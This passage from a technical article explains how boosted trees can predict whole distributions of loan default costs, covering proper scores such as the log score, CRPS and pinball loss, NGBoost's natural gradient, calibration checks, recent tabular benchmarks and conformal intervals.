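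Early stopping cannot prevent such failures, because it relies on validation cases from the same population as the training data. A lender has the same problem if its applicants change after the correction. MCGrad also handles only yes-or-no outcomes, so it could not correct separate forecasts for late repayment and default.

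## Boosted trees that predict whole distributions

So far, the lender has assumed that every default costs 9,000 pounds, but real costs vary with how much the borrower has repaid and how much the lender can recover. Suppose a default on a secured loan costs between 8,000 and 10,000 pounds, with an average of 9,000, while a default on an unsecured loan costs either 2,000 or 16,000 pounds with equal probability. Boosted trees trained on squared error predict 9,000 pounds for both, because the mean has the lowest expected squared error. A lender deciding how much cash to hold also needs to know how much the cost may differ from the mean.

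Trees can learn this spread if they minimise a proper score for a whole distribution. The expected value of such a score is lowest when the forecast distribution matches the true one.

### Log score and CRPS

The log score extends log loss to numerical outcomes. If the forecast has density f and the outcome is y, the score is −ln f(y). For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

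ln σ + z²/2 + 0.919, where z = (y − μ)/σ

Minimising this score is the same as minimising squared error if σ is fixed at one value for every case. If σ can vary, the first term rewards narrow forecasts and the second penalises outcomes far from the mean.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses the forecast's cumulative probabilities instead of its density. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

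CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx, over all x

where 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. Every threshold x defines a yes-or-no event, such as "the default costs at most 5,000 pounds", and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these events. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. For a normal forecast it has the closed form

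σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The table scores two forecasts with a mean of 9,000 pounds. Lower is better for both scores.

| Actual cost | Log score, σ = 3,000 | Log score, σ = 1,000 | CRPS, σ = 3,000 | CRPS, σ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 8.93 | 7.83 | 701 | 234 |
| 12,000 | 9.43 | 12.33 | 1,807 | 2,437 |
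| 18,000 | 13.43 | 48.33 | 7,310 | 8,436 |

On both scores, the narrow forecast does better when the cost is exactly 9,000, and the wide one does better in the other two rows. The log score penalises a confident miss more heavily. With a normal forecast, it grows with the square of the error, while the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the error, so a few extreme costs have less influence on a model trained on the CRPS. Log scores depend on the unit of measurement. If costs were in thousands of pounds, every log score in the table would be 6.9 lower, and some would be negative at smaller values of σ, but the differences between forecasts would stay the same.

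### Pinball loss and crossing quantiles

Sometimes the lender needs only one point of the distribution, such as the amount that will cover the cost of nine defaults in ten. This is the 0.9 quantile. The pinball loss for a forecast r of the quantile at level τ is

τ(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r

At τ = 0.9, the pinball loss is 900 for a forecast that is 1,000 pounds too low and 100 for one that is 1,000 pounds too high. The derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast r is −τ for outcomes above r and 1 − τ for outcomes below it, so the average derivative is the probability of an outcome below r, minus τ. This is zero when r is the true τ-quantile. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels τ from 0 to 1.

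Like absolute error, the pinball loss has a second derivative of zero, so a second-order booster cannot use it to size its steps. Replacing the Hessian with 1 produces steps that ignore the scale of the outcome. At τ = 0.9, each tree can raise a forecast by at most 0.9 pounds before the learning rate is applied, so 1,000 trees with a learning rate of 0.1 can raise it by at most 90 pounds. A better solution is to use the gradients only to choose splits and then set each leaf to the τ quantile of its residuals, as Friedman did with medians for absolute error.

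A lender can approximate a whole distribution by predicting many quantiles, but if separate trees predict each one, the quantiles can cross. For example, one set of trees may predict a 0.5 quantile of 9,000 pounds while another predicts a 0.9 quantile of 8,500, even though a 0.9 quantile can't be lower than a 0.5 quantile. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, repair such forecasts by replacing each quantile with the highest value predicted at its own level or any lower one, so the 0.9 quantile would also become 9,000. The repaired forecast is a valid distribution, but it puts 40 per cent of the probability on exactly 9,000 pounds, unless quantiles predicted between those levels spread it out.

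### NGBoost step by step

The other common approach assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, and uses boosted trees to predict its parameters. Duan, Avati and colleagues (2020), in *NGBoost*, describe a general method for doing this. The user chooses the family, a proper score and a type of small model, usually a shallow tree. For a normal distribution the parameters are μ and ln σ, because ln σ can take any value while σ must be positive. Training then goes as follows:

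1. Give every case the same μ and ln σ, chosen to minimise the total score.
2. For each case, compute the gradient of the score with respect to μ and ln σ.
3. Convert it to the natural gradient, which allows for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution.
4. Fit one tree to the μ components and another to the ln σ components.
5. Search for a single step size for both trees. Start at 1 and halve it until the step lowers the total score.
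6. Multiply the step by a learning rate, typically 0.1 or 0.01, update the parameters, and return to step 2.

The natural gradient gives the method its name. For the log score of a normal distribution, the ordinary gradient is

(−z/σ, 1 − z²)

The first component is the derivative with respect to μ and the second is the derivative with respect to ln σ. Multiplying it by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix gives the natural gradient. This matrix is the average product of the gradient with itself, over outcomes drawn from the forecast. For a normal distribution, z² averages 1 and (1 − z²)² averages 2, while the cross term averages zero. The matrix therefore has 1/σ² and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the natural gradient is

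(−(y − μ), (1 − z²)/2)

The first component is the ordinary residual with its sign reversed, so NGBoost updates the mean in the same direction as boosting on squared error.

### Why the ordinary gradient works badly

Suppose the current forecast has a mean of 9,000 pounds and a standard deviation of 3,000. The table gives the step against each gradient, before the step search and the learning rate are applied.

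| Actual cost | Ordinary step in μ | Ordinary step in ln σ | Natural step in μ | Natural step in ln σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 12,000 | 0.00033 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 18,000 | 0.001 | 8 | 9,000 | 4 |

With the ordinary gradient, the spread changes quickly while the mean hardly moves. A single step size cannot fix this, because a factor large enough to move the mean by a few hundred pounds would also multiply the changes in ln σ by nearly a million.

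Measuring costs in thousands of pounds helps, because the ordinary steps in the mean become 333 and 1,000 pounds. But it is odd that a change of unit makes them a million times larger. A second problem occurs in any unit. Suppose, in thousands of pounds, that the initial mean is 9 and the initial σ is 3, and that one group of loans has costs within about 0.5 of that mean and another has costs near 15. The first group's σ shrinks quickly, while the second group's mean moves towards 15 with a step of only 0.67. Once the first group's σ has fallen to 0.5, a cost 0.5 from the mean produces a step of 2, three times the step for the second group, whose mean is wrong by 6. The next trees therefore fit noise in the first group. Duan and colleagues call examples near the initial mean "lucky", and show in a simulation that the model overfits them and underfits the rest. With the natural gradient, the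 two steps would be 0.5 and 6.

The Hessian does not solve the problem either, because the loss is not convex in μ and ln σ. The Hessian's determinant is −2z²/σ², which is negative unless the outcome equals the mean. The Fisher information is the Hessian averaged over outcomes drawn from the forecast, and XGBoost's documentation suggests it as a substitute for losses with negative Hessians.

*Multivariate Probabilistic Regression with Natural Gradient Boosting* (O'Malley, Lumpkin and colleagues, 2021) extends NGBoost to several outcomes at once. In the paper's example, the probability that a day has at most 2 millimetres of rain and stays below 12 degrees is 0.14 if the two outcomes are assumed to be independent and 0.25 if they can be correlated. NGBoost needs a separate series of trees for each parameter, and the number of parameters rises from five for two outcomes to 65 for ten.

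### NGBoost's results in 2020

Duan and colleagues tested NGBoost on ten public data sets with between 308 and 515,345 cases, using a normal distribution, the log score and trees of depth three. NGBoost was competitive with the neural networks of the time, especially on the smaller data sets. On data about building energy use, for example, its average log score was 0.60, compared with 1.38 for an ensemble of neural networks (lower is better). On data about the movement of a robot arm, the neural networks did better, scoring −1.20 against NGBoost's −0.49.

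They also replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. The natural gradient beat the ordinary gradient on nine of the ten data sets, and a second-order method did worse than both on all ten. With the ordinary gradient, letting the spread vary gave a worse score than holding it constant on seven data sets. A flexible model trained on a proper score can therefore do worse than a rigid one if its training steps are badly scaled.

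Predicting the spread as well as the mean made NGBoost slightly less accurate. Ordinary gradient boosting, tuned for squared error, predicted the mean better than NGBoost on nine data sets and tied with it on the tenth.

### Calibration of distributions

A predictive distribution is calibrated if outcomes fall below its quantiles as often as they should. To check all quantiles together, an analyst computes the probability integral transform, or PIT, of each test case:

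u = F(y)

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the outcomes come from the forecast distributions and these are continuous, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and too many near 0.5 mean that they are too wide. A common summary, PIT–KS, is the largest gap between any level from 0 to 1 and the share of PIT values below it.

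Coverage is the share of outcomes inside a stated interval. The range from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile should contain 90 per cent of outcomes. If a normal forecast has the right mean but half the true standard deviation, its 90 per cent interval contains only 59 per cent of them.

Like the base-rate forecast for yes-or-no events, a single distribution taken from past costs has good coverage but does not distinguish one loan from another. Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, which depends on an interval's width as well as its coverage. For a 90 per cent interval, the score is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. An interval from 4,000 to 14,000 pounds scores 10,000 if it contains the cost, and 30,000 if the cost is 15,000.

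As with calibration, good average coverage can hide errors in particular groups. If the intervals cover 75 per cent of the costs for a quarter of the defaults and 95 per cent for the rest, overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent.

### Tree methods compared in 2026

*Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* (Koemen, 2026) compares several tree methods on 11 data sets, with training sets of 256 to 44,583 cases. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's CRPS to that of a forecast that ignores the features, so higher is better. The last column shows how far, on average, the actual coverage of the 90 per cent intervals is from 90 per cent.

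| Method | How it represents the distribution | CRPS skill | Coverage error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffGBM, most accurate version | Samples | 0.725 | 4.9 |
| DiffGBM, fast version | Samples | 0.707 | 2.9 |
| Treeffuser | Samples | 0.699 | 4.7 |
| LightGBM with pinball loss | Quantiles | 0.694 | 4.5 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | Combined normal distributions | 0.685 | 3.6 |
| iBUG | Similar training cases | 0.679 | 5.2 |
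| CatBoost with uncertainty | Mean and variance | 0.666 | 8.0 |
| NGBoost | Parameters of a chosen family | 0.626 | 11.1 |

Treeffuser trains boosted trees to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the outcomes. To forecast a case, it starts with random noise and uses the trees to turn the noise into a plausible outcome in many small steps. Repeating this 200 times gives 200 samples from the predictive distribution. DiffGBM is Koemen's extension of Treeffuser. iBUG forms a distribution from the outcomes of the most similar training cases, and judges similarity by how the boosted trees group cases.

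NGBoost came last on both measures, but it was fast. On the ten smaller data sets, it took about 8 seconds on average to fit and forecast, compared with 323 seconds for the most accurate version of DiffGBM. Quantile LightGBM came close to the sampling methods without generating samples, so it is a reasonable first choice for someone who already uses LightGBM.

### Foundation models for tables

Koemen's comparison does not include foundation models, which have done much better than boosted trees on small data sets. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) ranked 51 models by CRPS on each of 101 data sets. The foundation models EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 did best, each with an average rank of 8.7. NGBoost's average rank was 39.8, and that of XGBoostLSS, which uses XGBoost to predict the parameters of a distribution, was 42.1. Both NGBoost and XGBoostLSS assumed normal distributions.

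These ranks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because about 20 of the 51 entries were fine-tuned versions of a single foundation model. The benchmark also used at most 2,400 training cases per data set, which Landsgesell and colleagues acknowledge may favour foundation models. Differences near the top are often tiny. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports later results on the same benchmark, in which two new foundation models took the first two of 62 places. The larger one's CRPS was within 1 per cent of that of LimiX-2, another foundation model, on 59 of the 101 data sets.

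The best model also depends on the score. The larger Kumo model ranked first on 28 of 37 measures, but other models led on the remaining nine, which score the predicted density or approximate the log score. A lender should therefore choose the score before comparing models.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on 81 data sets with up to 5,000 training cases. They divided each CRPS by the standard deviation of the training outcomes to make the data sets comparable. The table gives medians, and lower is better for both measures.

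| Model | Scaled CRPS | PIT–KS |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.134 | 0.047 |
| BART | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| XGBoost with pinball loss, tuned | 0.244 | 0.190 |
| XGBoost with pinball loss, fixed settings | 0.363 | 0.355 |

BART, or Bayesian additive regression trees, also adds up small trees, but it draws many sums that fit the data plausibly instead of building one. Quantile boosting can probably do better than the XGBoost results suggest. Zhao and colleagues limited XGBoost to 256 rounds, and its intervals were the widest and among the least reliable. With fixed settings it explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the median data set, compared with 85 per cent for BART, so it also predicted the mean poorly. Quantile LightGBM did not have these problems in Koemen's tests.

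Neither benchmark trained models on more than 5,000 cases, so they do not show which method would predict costs best for a lender with a million past loans.

### When the family is wrong

Minimising a proper score can recover the true distribution only if the chosen family of distributions includes it. Gneiting and Raftery assume this when they argue that minimising the score recovers the true parameters. Duan and colleagues leave open what NGBoost converges to when the assumption fails.

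A normal distribution fits the unsecured loans badly, because they cost either 2,000 or 16,000 pounds. With unlimited data, minimising the expected log score gives a normal distribution with a mean of 9,000 pounds and a standard deviation of 7,000. The mean is right, but the forecast gives a probability of 33 per cent to costs between 6,000 and 12,000 pounds, which never occur, and 10 per cent to costs below zero. Every outcome falls inside its 90 per cent interval but outside its 50 per cent interval. The error is visible in the PIT values, which are all either 0.16 or 0.84.

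Training on the CRPS gives the same mean but a standard deviation of about 8,400 pounds. Minimizing either score would recover the true distribution if the family contained it. The family doesn't contain it here, so the two scores lead to different approximations.

A lender can choose a family of distributions that suits the outcome, such as a mixture of two normal distributions for these loans, or avoid assuming one by predicting quantiles or samples. Among the tree methods in Koemen's comparison, the two that predict a few parameters, CatBoost and NGBoost, had the lowest skill and the largest coverage errors, as one would expect if the families they assume were often wrong. But removing the assumption is not enough by itself, since a method in *ScoringBench* that estimates the density from a random forest without assuming a family had an average rank of 39.6, almost the same as NGBoost's.

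### Noise and ignorance

Even with the right distribution family, the predicted spread describes only the noise in the outcome, called aleatoric uncertainty. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true distribution when data are scarce. O'Malley and colleagues also describe NGBoost's forecasts as measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose one leaf contains the costs of five past defaults and another contains 500. Both have a mean of 9,000 pounds and a standard deviation of 3,000, so a tree that minimises the log score makes the same forecast for both. But the standard error of the mean is about 1,340 pounds in the first leaf and 134 in the second. A standard deviation calculated from five cases also tends to be too small. If costs are normally distributed, a 90 per cent interval based on five cases contains a new cost only about 75 per cent of the time, while one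 based on 500 does so very close to 90 per cent of the time.

The distinction makes little difference for a single yes-or-no decision. A lender with a threshold of 0.10 should act the same way on a best estimate of 0.08 whether it is based on 50 past borrowers or 5,000. The distinction matters for a portfolio, because an error in the estimate affects all the loans together. If 1,000 borrowers each have a known default risk of 0.10 and default independently, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of 9.5. If the lender's estimate of their common risk has a standard error of 0.03, the standard deviation rises to about 31.

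### Ensembles of boosted models

To estimate ignorance, the lender can train several boosted models on different random samples of the data and compare their forecasts. The variance of the combined forecast then has two parts:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

In the leaf with five defaults, the single model's variance is 9 million. Models trained on bootstrap samples of those five cases would predict a variance of 7.2 million on average, which estimates noise, and their means would have a variance of 1.8 million, which estimates ignorance. The ensemble separates the two parts, but they still add up to 9 million, so in this example its combined intervals are no wider than the single model's.

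In practice, ensembles can improve a score without improving calibration. When Zhao and colleagues increased the ensemble size from 1 to 32 for seven foundation models, the median CRPS, a proper score, improved for all seven, but PIT–KS, a measure of calibration, improved for only three. Ensembles of boosted trees may behave differently.

Disagreement among models can also be a poor warning about unfamiliar applicants. Outside the range of the training data, a tree repeats the value of its outermost leaf. If the largest loan in the data was 20,000 pounds, all the models may give similar predictions for a loan of 100,000. Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting, which Koemen lists among related methods, adds random noise during training and is designed to estimate this kind of uncertainty and detect cases unlike the training data. BART's many sums of trees also reflect this uncertainty, and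 its 90 per cent intervals in *TabReliBench* tended to be too wide.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods correct the coverage of intervals but don't show why it was wrong. In conformalised quantile regression, the lender trains a model to predict the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of the cost. For each of 99 held-out defaults, it calculates how far the cost lies outside the predicted interval, counting the distance as negative if the cost is inside. It sorts the 99 distances and moves both ends of every new interval outward by the 90th smallest. If that distance is 600 pounds, an interval from 4,000 to 14,000 pounds becomes 3,400 to 14,600. If it is negative, the interval shrinks.

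This works because a new default from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering. Its distance is therefore among the 90 smallest at least 90 per cent of the time, and the corrected interval contains its cost at least that often. The guarantee does not depend on the family, the score or the quality of the model, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

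However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Zhao and colleagues used half the test cases in each data set to look for the part with the lowest coverage, and the other half to measure coverage there. Conformalised quantile regression brought BART's overall coverage close to 90 per cent and made its intervals considerably narrower, but coverage in the worst part often fell. They tested nine conformal methods, including several that adjust the correction to the features, and none consistently solved this problem.

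Conformal correction may not improve a proper score either. Landsgesell and colleagues applied it to TabICLv2, a foundation model that already predicts quantiles, and found no improvement in the interval score or the other proper scores. The correction is more useful to a lender whose boosted trees have poor coverage, as long as future defaults resemble the held-out ones. If a recession lowers the value of the collateral, costs may exceed the corrected intervals far more than 10 per cent of the time.
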